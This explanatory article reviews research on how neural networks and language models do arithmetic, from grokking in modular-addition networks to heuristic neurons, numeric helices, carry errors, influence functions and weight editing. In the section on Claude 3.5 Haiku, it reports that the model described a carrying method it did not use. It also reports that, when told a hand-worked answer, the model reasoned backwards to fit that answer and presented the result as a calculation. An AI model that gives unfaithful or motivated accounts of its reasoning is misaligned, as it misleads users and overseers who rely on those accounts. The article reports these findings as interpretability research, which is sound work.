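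The theory implies a critical dataset size, below which memorising the sums takes smaller weights than using the rule. A network that has learned the rule should therefore lose it if training continues on too few sums. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole addition table modulo 113 until they got every sum right, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 sums. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell to near zero, while accuracy on the training sums remained perfect. They call this ungrokking. It happened even though all the training sums were correct and so consistent with the rule. As the theory predicted, accuracy collapsed at about the same dataset size whatever the strength of the weight decay.

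Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with both. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six ended with middling accuracy on new sums, one of them at 83%. Others stayed at a middling score for millions of epochs before getting everything right.

These results are strong because Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before anyone had seen it, but their account is incomplete. It relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues did not use in their division example. Varma and colleagues suggest that the training procedure may also favour efficient circuits, but they did not test this. The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach roughly 70% accuracy on new ones, whereas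 networks that had already learned the rule kept that level with only 800 to 1,000. The theory also does not explain why the rule is slower to learn.

### Wrong answers alongside the rule

A network that has learned the rule no longer needs to memorise correct answers, but it can reproduce wrong ones only by memorising them. Doshi and colleagues trained a network on sums where 35% of the answers were wrong. It memorised the wrong answers and still applied the rule to new sums.

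To find out which of its 500 neurons did which job, Doshi and colleagues used the fact that the rule works through waves. They split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies, with sizes f₁, f₂ and so on, and calculated the inverse participation ratio:

IPR = (f₁⁴ + f₂⁴ + ...) / (f₁² + f₂² + ...)².

The ratio is high when one wave dominates the weights and low when they are a mix of many waves. The neurons formed two distinct groups, one with high ratios and one with low.

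They then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest ratios, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorised but kept the rule. Starting with the highest ratios had the opposite effect. This second result rules out the explanation that the memorised answers were simply more fragile and would be lost first whichever neurons were removed.

With strong weight decay, the network instead gave the correct sum even where its training data had a wrong one. It therefore matched only about 65% of the answers in its training data, but got about 100% of new sums right. Few low-ratio neurons remained. The same network can therefore memorise the errors or ignore them, depending on how strong the experimenter makes the weight decay.

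The division into two groups of neurons does not hold for every network. Liu and Lu's network did much worse on new sums when they kept the strongest wave only in the neurons that contributed most to the rule than when they kept it in every neuron, so the discarded neurons must have carried part of the rule too.

### Memorised errors that depend on the rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a closer connection between the two. They trained small transformers on 40,000 ordinary sums of four-digit numbers, in which 5% of the answers were wrong. For example, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

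These networks learned the rule first. After 4,000 steps, they gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong training answers, although they had never seen the correct answers to those sums. They began to reproduce the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. Grokking happens in the reverse order. One possible reason for the difference is that these networks read numbers digit by digit, and digits carry much more information about addition than arbitrary symbols do.

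The network went on calculating the right answer even after memorising a wrong one. Du and colleagues translated the activity in each layer into the digit the network would have produced if it had stopped there. In the third of the four layers, this was the correct digit for about half of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about a tenth. In the last layer, it was almost always the memorised digit.

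A second task tested whether the memorised answers depended on the calculation. The networks learned facts about invented people, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. They then had to answer questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Working out the answer requires finding Drew first, but a network could memorise a wrong answer by linking it directly to the question. When Du and colleagues erased the information about the intermediate person (Drew, in this example) from the network's activity, the network still became much less likely to give the memorised wrong answers. The effect on correct answers to new questions was even larger. They also traced the circuits for both kinds of answer, and the circuit for the correct answers lay largely inside the circuit for the memorised ones.

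The addition network memorised errors by slightly changing neurons it already used to apply the rule. One neuron was active when a sum fell between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. The training data gave the wrong answer 6108 for 3536 + 4028, which is 7564. As the network memorised this error, the neuron's activity for that sum dropped from 2.07 to 0.18, but its general pattern of activity stayed much the same. When Du and colleagues restored the activity from before memorisation, the network stopped giving most of the wrong answers it had memorised and got every new sum in their test right.

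In these networks, a memorised error is more like a correction applied to the rule's output, which counts against the idea that memorised answers and rules are always stored separately. The dependence is mainly one-way, since disrupting the rule damages the memorised errors but undoing the memorisation leaves the rule intact. It therefore still makes sense to ask which answers come from the rule alone, even if no one can divide the network cleanly into two parts. Doshi and colleagues' removal experiments also show that in some networks memorisation and the rule are largely separate.

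### From small networks to large ones

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to read a rule from the weights of a network with one layer and one task. It helped that mathematicians already knew how to describe modular addition with waves. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some other modular operations have no such exact description, and it has to use different indicators of progress for addition and multiplication. If the measures have to change between two operations on the same numbers, they are unlikely to apply directly to a language model.

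The sudden jump may not carry over to language models either. Varma and colleagues attribute it to the network having only two kinds of circuit, one learned quickly but inefficient, the other learned slowly but efficient. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and the researchers expect these to vary widely in learning speed and efficiency. The model might then improve gradually, with no single moment when it stops memorising and starts to generalise.

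Du and colleagues' networks were also small, and started from random weights. Unlike those networks, a large model can write out its working, and it may already be able to add before it encounters a wrong sum. Large models do add ordinary numbers, but these experiments don't establish that they use a single complete rule. With modular addition, researchers can check all 12,769 sums and know that the rule never fails. Four-digit addition has 16 million sums, even with the limited range of numbers that Du and colleagues used.

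## How language models add ordinary numbers

A large language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums occur in its training text. Researchers have found that language models use many partial rules, each of which narrows down the answer, and that together these rules usually pick out the right one. The small networks trained on modular addition differed in that they ended up with stored answers, a complete rule, or some mixture of the two.

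### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied GPT-J, a similar model called Pythia-6.9B, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and the four basic operations. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens. Every answer here was a single token, so the model had to produce all of "158" in one step, without writing out any working.

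Researchers found the parts of the smaller Llama model that did the arithmetic by running it on one sum, replacing one component's activity with its activity from a different sum, and measuring how much the answer shifted. A few components copied the two numbers and the operation to the position after the equals sign. Neurons in the second half of the network then produced the answer, and about 200 neurons in each layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough.

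Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for every pair of numbers, and many of the patterns were easy to recognise. One neuron was active in subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180. Another responded to numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and another to sums with a 6 in the tens place. To classify the neurons, they listed the sums that fitted each pattern and compared them with the same number of sums that activated the neuron most strongly. If the two lists overlapped by more than 60%, they counted the neuron as implementing that heuristic. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation implemented at least one heuristic.

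Each heuristic slightly raises the scores of a set of answers. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one heuristic raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises those of answers ending in 8, and a third raises those of answers with a 5 in the tens place. No single heuristic is enough to work out the answer, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise.

Disabling every neuron for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy on the sums that fitted it from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still got many of the affected sums right because other heuristics still supported the correct answer. Nikankin and colleagues then disabled neurons from several of the heuristics that applied to each individual sum. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while disabling the same number of randomly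 chosen heuristic neurons did much less damage.

The neuron for results between 150 and 180 contributes to more than 4,000 different subtractions, so it can't be holding the answer to any one of them, as an entry in a stored table would. The models also make mistakes that a complete rule would not: the smaller Llama model got 97% of additions and 84% of multiplications right. Nikankin and colleagues call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" because the partial rules seem unrelated and seem to work in no particular order. Slightly more heuristics applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they gave the correct answer less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail on sums to which too few heuristics applied.

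The heuristics also accumulated gradually across saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from different stages of training, without the sudden jump seen in small networks. They already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do any.

One weakness of the study is that the researchers chose the categories by looking at the plots. A neuron can match a pattern that is easy to name even if another pattern would better describe what the neuron does.

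### The sum 36 + 59

Researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. Their method, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model that are hard to interpret with more readable components trained to approximate them. The researchers then follow the calculation through this replacement model's features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to a recognisable property of the text.

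The model calculates the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the result by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives an answer near 92. The other path computes only the last digit. It uses a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

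Children learn at school to add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry the 1. The model doesn't need to carry, because the estimate is enough to determine which ten the answer falls in. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum, because if it were further out, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85 or 105.

The model has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as many people have. It can use this fact whenever one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which covers 200 of the 10,000 possible sums of two numbers below 100, including sums that never appeared in the training data. Memorisation is therefore one part of a method that generalises.

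The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation started at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used the feature to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This intervention is important evidence because a trace through an approximate copy of the model could be misleading on its own.

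### Asking the model for its method

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again within this conversation and found the same two paths as before, with no carrying.

According to the researchers, the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate its training text, in which people describe the schoolbook method. Its own method of adding developed because it produced correct answers, and nothing in the training required the explanations to match it.

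A system's own explanation is therefore a poor test of how it reached an answer. A model that recites the schoolbook method shows that it can describe carrying, but it might give the same description if it had recalled the whole answer from memory. A poor explanation is equally weak evidence that a system has no rule, since people follow grammar rules they cannot state.

### Numbers on a helix

The evidence for a more unified mechanism comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. (In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, GPT-J managed only 23% of additions, but those went up to 300 and came with no instructions.)

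Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on several circles, much as the modular-addition networks did. A point that moves forward while going round a circle traces a helix, so they call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is how far one can count before returning to the starting point. For a number a, the representation is a weighted combination of a itself and, for each period T,

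cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T).

To add two numbers, the model can add their positions on each circle. For 36 + 59, counting positions in steps of one, this gives:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | It is about 95 |

Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 but 36° apart on the circle of 10, which makes the last digit much easier to read. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly computes a rough size and an exact last digit separately.

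Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by running it on one sum and replacing its activity for the first number with its activity for a different one. This raised the score of the new correct answer by up to 8.34 points, depending on the layer. When they inserted only the part of that activity the helix captured, the score still rose by up to 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a standard statistical summary of the activity. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not have this effect.

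They also traced the calculation through the layers of GPT-J. Layers 9 to 14 mostly bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for their sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, though they suspect it uses the formula for cos(x + y). They add that this may be only one of several methods the models use, partly because the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama than in the other two models.

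### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two studies may often be describing the same neurons, even though they seem to contradict each other. A neuron that follows a wave of period 5 is most active for every fifth number, so on Nikankin and colleagues' plots it would look like a heuristic for numbers with a particular remainder when divided by 5.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) connected individual neurons to the circles. They found 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 0.2% of those in the layer, that contribute heavily to addition. Disabling them cut accuracy from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons of that type in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period, and the neurons in a group jointly calculate the sum's position on the circle with that period. Two of the 28 deal with whether the sum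 is odd or even, and disabling just those two made the model more likely to give a neighbouring answer, such as 13 or 15 instead of 14.

The model uses the same neurons for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked what month is six months after August, it first calculates 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. The model often calculated the right sum even when it named the wrong month. In questions like "twenty months after October", the transferred activity produced the correct sum in 63% of cases.

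The findings are therefore largely compatible. Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe what groups of neurons calculate together. The two teams still disagree about whether the neurons implement a collection of unrelated rules. For addition, the 2026 results suggest that the rules are related, because neurons that look like separate heuristics work together to calculate one quantity. The evidence for a single mechanism is weaker for other kinds of arithmetic. The helix captured less of what GPT-J used to multiply by 1.5 or divide by 5, and Nikankin and colleagues found that roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it.

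The interventions show that Llama and GPT-J use periodic patterns to add. Finding the patterns alone would not show this. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that many kinds of language model represent numbers with periodic patterns, but that a probe cannot always recover remainders from them.

Like the circles in the modular-addition networks, the helix is at least part of a structural model. But it is imprecise, and a method that works for numbers below 100 may not work for longer ones. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that heuristics and more principled mechanisms coexist in the same model, and that the useful question is which of them handle a given task.

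### Longer numbers

Carrying becomes difficult when an answer is too long for a single token. People add from the right, but a language model writes the leftmost digit first, and that digit can depend on carries from every column to its right. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the tens carry only if the units do. The units add up to 12, so both columns carry and the answer starts with 4.

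Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that models look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. When adding two numbers, this is enough to determine the carry unless the two digits in the next column add up to 9, which happens for 10% of random pairs. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2, and it remains uncertain if the digits in the next column add up to 8, 9, 18 or 19, which happens 20% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues found that the method worked fairly well for two numbers but failed for more.

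Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes one digit per token, on sums of three ten-digit numbers. It got 86.26% of digits right, and most errors were off by one. They explain these errors by supposing that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity,

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + ...,

where r₁ is the total of the next column to the right, r₂ the total of the one after that, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so Φ for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1.

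According to Wen and colleagues, the model's estimate of Φ has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.05. This hardly matters when Φ is 1.51. But if Φ were 1.02, the estimate would fall below 1 about a third of the time, and the digit would come out one too low. The model's errors did cluster where Φ was close to a whole number. A random error of this size also fits the finding about looking one digit ahead, because the third column to the right can add at most 0.027 to Φ, which is less than the typical error.

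To check that the carry was the main problem, they used probes to read the column total and the carry from the model's activity, then combined the two to get a digit. The digit was correct 86.7% of the time. Supplying the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while supplying the true column total raised it only to 90.5%.

Despite these errors, networks like these can learn to carry. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan (2026) trained a small network on four-digit multiplication and found that it represented the carry explicitly when the numbers were in a suitable format. Satariyan considers this consistent with large models' use of heuristics, because the training data for those models never forced them to carry systematically.

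### Written steps and calculators

A model can avoid predicting a distant carry by writing out its working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. MathWorks' *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a demonstration that trains a small network to add, includes a format in which the network writes each column's digit and carry as it goes. Each carry is then a token that the network can read back, so it never has to estimate the effect of many columns at once. Qwen3-4B's score is for a small model without a chain of thought, so it doesn't show how well larger models add when they write out their steps.

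The steps a model writes before its answer can affect that answer, unlike the explanation Claude 3.5 Haiku gave afterwards, but they still may not show how the model reached its result. The Anthropic researchers gave Haiku a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku could not calculate the cosine directly. The trace showed that it worked backwards from the suggested answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. In another problem, which required the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal calculation.

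A model with a calculator tool only has to choose the operation and copy the numbers correctly, and an ordinary program does the arithmetic. The answer can be exact for numbers of almost any length. A correct answer is evidence that the model recognised which calculation was needed, but not that it can add without the tool.

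## Recalled facts and learned procedures in language models

A language model can work out 36 + 59 even if the sum never appeared in its training text, but it can't work out the year a particular library opened and has to have stored it. Comparing subjects within one model is therefore a natural way to look for a mix of recalled facts and learned procedures. Researchers have done this by tracing answers back to the training text, and by altering a model to see which subjects it gets worse at.

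### Phrase frequency

If a model answers by recalling text, it should do best where the relevant words often occur together in its training text. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues tested this in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024), mainly on the Pythia models, whose training text is public. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), school maths word problems (GSM8K) and translation between European languages.

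For each item, they picked out a short phrase x from the question and a phrase y of similar meaning from the correct answer. They then estimated from the training text how likely y is to accompany x:

P(y | x) = (number of times x and y occur in the same document) / (number of times x occurs).

Finally, they ranked the phrase pairs by this estimate and by the probability the model gave to y, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. On TriviaQA, the correlation rose above 0.35 and grew with model size. On MMLU questions that mainly require knowledge, it was above 0.25 but shrank in larger models. There was no statistically significant correlation on translation or GSM8K.

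Wang and colleagues count a strong correlation as memorisation and a weak one as generalisation, which is too simple for GSM8K. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of those problems, so the correlation may be missing because their output is poor, not because they generalise. The translation result is more convincing because the larger models translated better and also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the training text.

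Frequency also matters outside factual recall. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced the nouns and verbs in test questions with synonyms, which were usually rarer in the training text. Accuracy fell by 16% to 27.5% of its original value on tests of physical common sense, cause and effect, and predicting the last word of a passage, and by less on tests of grammar. Some of the drop may have come from awkward wording, because a dictionary synonym doesn't always suit the sentence. However, a language model judged that about 95% of a sample of the reworded questions had kept their meaning.

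### Documents that influence an answer

Counting phrases can't show which documents a model learned an answer from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached this by asking how an answer would change if one document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without each document in turn would settle the matter, but it would take far too much computing. They instead used a method called influence functions, which estimates the effect from the finished model:

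1. Calculate how strongly training on the document pushes each weight, and in which direction.
2. Work out how far each weight would move. This depends on the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the training data holds the weight in place, so the same push moves it less.
3. Calculate how much the probability of the answer changes as each weight moves.
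4. Multiply each weight's movement by its effect on the answer, and add up the results.

In symbols,

influence = gₐ · H⁻¹g_d,

where g_d lists the document's pushes on the weights, H contains the curvatures, and gₐ lists the effect of each weight on the logarithm of the answer's probability. Take a model with just two weights, and suppose that a document pushes them by 2 and 1. If their curvatures are 4 and 1, they move by 0.5 and 1. If the answer depends only on the first weight, with an effect of 3 per unit, the document's influence is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

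Real models have billions of weights, so Ruis and colleagues had to approximate H. To check the method, they used a smaller training set, deleted the documents the method ranked highest, and retrained the model. Accuracy fell more than when they deleted the same number of documents at random.

They then scored 5 million documents, a small sample of the training text, for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. Each mathematical question required two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a simple equation, and the models wrote out their working.

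For the smaller model, the answer to a factual question appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time, compared with 7.4% for mathematical questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which may explain its lower percentage on them.

The documents that mattered for the mathematics questions mostly showed how to do a similar calculation. For the slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that divides the difference in height by the difference in horizontal position. Documents explaining how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed. Most factual questions had no such documents in common.

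Another possible explanation, which Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, is that documents containing the mathematical answers are so rare that their sample missed them. This is unlikely for the two-step sums, because for 13 of the 20 they found answers to individual steps in sampled documents ranked outside the top 500. The evidence against this explanation is weaker for slopes and equations, where they found answers to only three steps.

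The results are good evidence that the models were not retrieving stored solutions to these problems, but they don't show what the models learned from the documents. A page of worked sums could equally teach a model a complete procedure or add to a bag of heuristics.

### What brain injuries can show

A language model may learn facts and procedures from different documents and still depend on the same weights for both. Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they ask whether a person's knowledge of multiplication tables is separate from their understanding of multiplication. *A neural disconnection hypothesis on impaired numerical processing* (Klein, Moeller and Willmes, 2013) describes an influential account in which adults retrieve facts such as 2 × 3 = 6 directly from long-term memory.

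In 1982, Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who could no longer reliably recall the answers to simple sums after a brain haemorrhage. He could still explain what the operations meant and give roughly correct answers. In 1994, Margarete Hittmair-Delazer and colleagues reported on a patient who had lost many multiplication facts but could work them out from others using the principles of arithmetic. Delazer and Thomas Benke described a patient with the reverse pattern in 1997, who still knew multiplication facts but had lost the understanding of arithmetic behind them.

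The third patient, who lost the concepts but kept the facts, is needed to show that the two are separate. The first two patients had the opposite pattern, which might occur only because retrieving exact facts is harder than explaining an operation, so that any brain damage would affect it first. That explanation cannot account for the third patient. Psychologists call a pair of opposite cases like these a double dissociation. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review of such studies, reports double dissociations between arithmetic facts and procedures as well as between facts and concepts.

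A double dissociation shows that each of two abilities depends on something the other can do without, though the two may still have other things in common. Doshi and colleagues found one in a small modular-addition network, where they could remove either the memorised errors or the rule and leave the other.

### Removing weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorised text from OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights, without locating each passage. Their method also relies on curvature. If a model has memorised a passage, a small change to its weights in a particular direction can ruin the recitation, so the curvature for that passage is high in that direction. But different passages depend on different directions. If one passage in 1,000 has a curvature of 100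 in some direction and the rest have none, the average is only 0.1, compared with 1 for a direction in which every text has a curvature of 1. Averaged over many texts, curvature is therefore low in the directions needed for single passages and high in those that many texts share.

The researchers ran the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the activity that entered it and the error signals that training would send back to it. They then found the main patterns vⱼ in the activity, with strengths μⱼ, and the main patterns uᵢ in the error signals, with strengths λᵢ. This allowed them to write W as a sum of components,

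W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ,

where Cᵢⱼ is the size of each component and λᵢμⱼ is its estimated average curvature. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. They did this in only three of the model's 32 layers, which they chose by testing which edits best reduced recitation.

These are some of the scores before and after the edit, in percent:

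| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised web text | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66 |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83 |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95 |
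| True-or-false logic expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106 |

Supplying the article made a large difference, which suggests that the edit damaged the model's access to its own stored facts more than its ability to read and answer questions. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% of its original value for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries.

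A word problem about sheep shows how specific the damage to arithmetic could be. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep, but it gave the sum of 20, 80 and 160 as 220 instead of 260.

Merullo and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier that they had trained with wrong labels on 10% of its pictures, so they knew which answers it must have memorised. It gave the wrong label it was trained on for 81.6% of those pictures before the edit and 3.5% afterwards, when it gave the true label for 66.5%. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. As with the small addition networks, removing the memorised errors revealed a general ability.

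### How close this comes to a double dissociation

Merullo and colleagues removed only the low-curvature components from the language model. This edit damaged recitation, factual recall and arithmetic, but mostly spared logic. A double dissociation would also require an edit that damages logic and leaves recitation intact, perhaps one that removes high-curvature components instead.

Without the other half, some of the difference could be due to how easily each test detects damage. To recite a web passage, the model had to produce 48 tokens in a row without a mistake. With an independent 7% chance of error on each token, it would succeed only about 3% of the time. On a true-or-false test, by contrast, a model that only guesses still gets half the answers right. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the edited model reproduced at least three-quarters of the passage in only 8.8% of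 cases, though a single early mistake can also throw off everything that follows.

The paper's results do contain a partial reversal. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues used an existing method called Balanced Subnet, which learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on a given list of memorised passages. The two edits had very different side effects, shown here as changes in percentage points:

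| Test | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia from memory | −13.2 | −1.4 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | −17.6 | −2.0 |
| Spotting fallacies in arguments | −2.0 | −8.8 |
| Choosing the natural order of adjectives | −4.4 | −18.4 |
| True-or-false logic expressions | +4.8 | −0.8 |

Damaging this model therefore doesn't always make facts and arithmetic fail first. But the comparison doesn't separate recall from logic, because Balanced Subnet barely affected the logic expressions. Balanced Subnet also reduced recitation of web text to 6.0%, nearly as much as the curvature edit did, although the model still recited 60.0% of the historical quotations. The resulting model sometimes repeated one word over and over, so some of its lost points may reflect broken output instead of a lost ability.

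It is also unclear what the low-curvature components contain. A low average curvature means that few texts depend on a component. That would be true of a stored fact, but also of a precise general method that is useful only for sums. Llama's 28 addition neurons, for example, would matter to very few texts in a general sample. Merullo and colleagues allow for this possibility and give the trigonometric method of addition as an example. The fall in arithmetic scores is therefore not evidence that OLMo had memorised its sums.

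### A direction between recall and reasoning

*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the activity of four models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, just before they begin to answer recall and reasoning questions. Some of the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. GPT-4o scored these from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning, and Hong and colleagues split them into two groups at 0.5. They then added mathematics problems to the reasoning group, and factual and humanities questions to the recall group.

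At a given layer, the model's activity is a long list of numbers, h. Hong and colleagues averaged h over each group of questions and took the difference:

r = (average h on reasoning questions) − (average h on recall questions).

This direction separated the two groups in all four models, in both English and Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along r correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's score. Programming problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

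To find out whether the direction affected the answers, they changed the activity while the model was working:

h′ = h + αr.

A positive α makes the model's activity more like its activity on reasoning questions, and a negative α makes it more like its activity on recall questions. With a positive α, Llama 3 8B's score on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro rose from 24.2% to 33.5%, and its score on GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. With a negative α, its score on the recall part of MMLU-Pro rose from 41.1% to 48.3%, and its score on PopQA from 33.4% to 35.6%. The effect varied between models. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, Gemma 2 9B gained 15.5 points but Mistral 7B only 0.9.

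Pushing the activity towards recall also lowered scores on GSM-Symbolic, a set of GSM8K problems with the numbers and other details changed. Scores on the original GSM8K problems fell less, and a slight push raised them. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models remembered some of these problems from their training data.

Unlike the curvature study, this experiment has effects in both directions. A single setting improves one kind of answer and worsens the other, which is more like a switch between two ways of working than like two separate stores. The experiment is not a double dissociation, because it doesn't damage one ability while leaving the other alone.

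The direction may also reflect the type of question more than how the model answers it. Many of the reasoning questions were about mathematics, and GPT-4o judged what a question seemed to require, not what each model did to answer it. If the direction represents "this looks like a calculation", strengthening it could help simply by making the model write out more working.

A further result from Hong and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They took 184 questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose position along r disagreed with GPT-4o's score. When they moved the activity to the other side, accuracy rose from zero to 21%. But because accuracy started at zero, any change to the answers could only have raised it. Random answers would have got roughly a tenth of the questions right, since MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options.

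### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

These experiments treat factual questions as tests of memory and mathematical ones as tests of reasoning. This division fails if a model needs to reason to remember a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google Research and the Technion, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

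They counted a fact as encoded, or stored somewhere in the model, if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. The model could do this by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. They counted a fact as known only if the model could also answer four questions without that text. For example, two asked for the venue given the band, and two asked for the band given the venue. To pass each test, the model had to be right in more than half of its gradable answers from eight attempts.

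GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. In models designed to reason before answering, a chain of thought recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

It is surprising that reasoning helps, because a fact like the link between Oasis and the Boardwalk cannot be deduced. Calderon and colleagues considered whether a chain of thought simply makes the answers more varied, which would raise the chance that one of the eight is right, but they found that the models became more consistent. They conclude that it mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored, much as people recall a name on the tip of their tongue by thinking about related things. The large difference between encoded and unencoded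 facts supports this, although a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed for a good guess.

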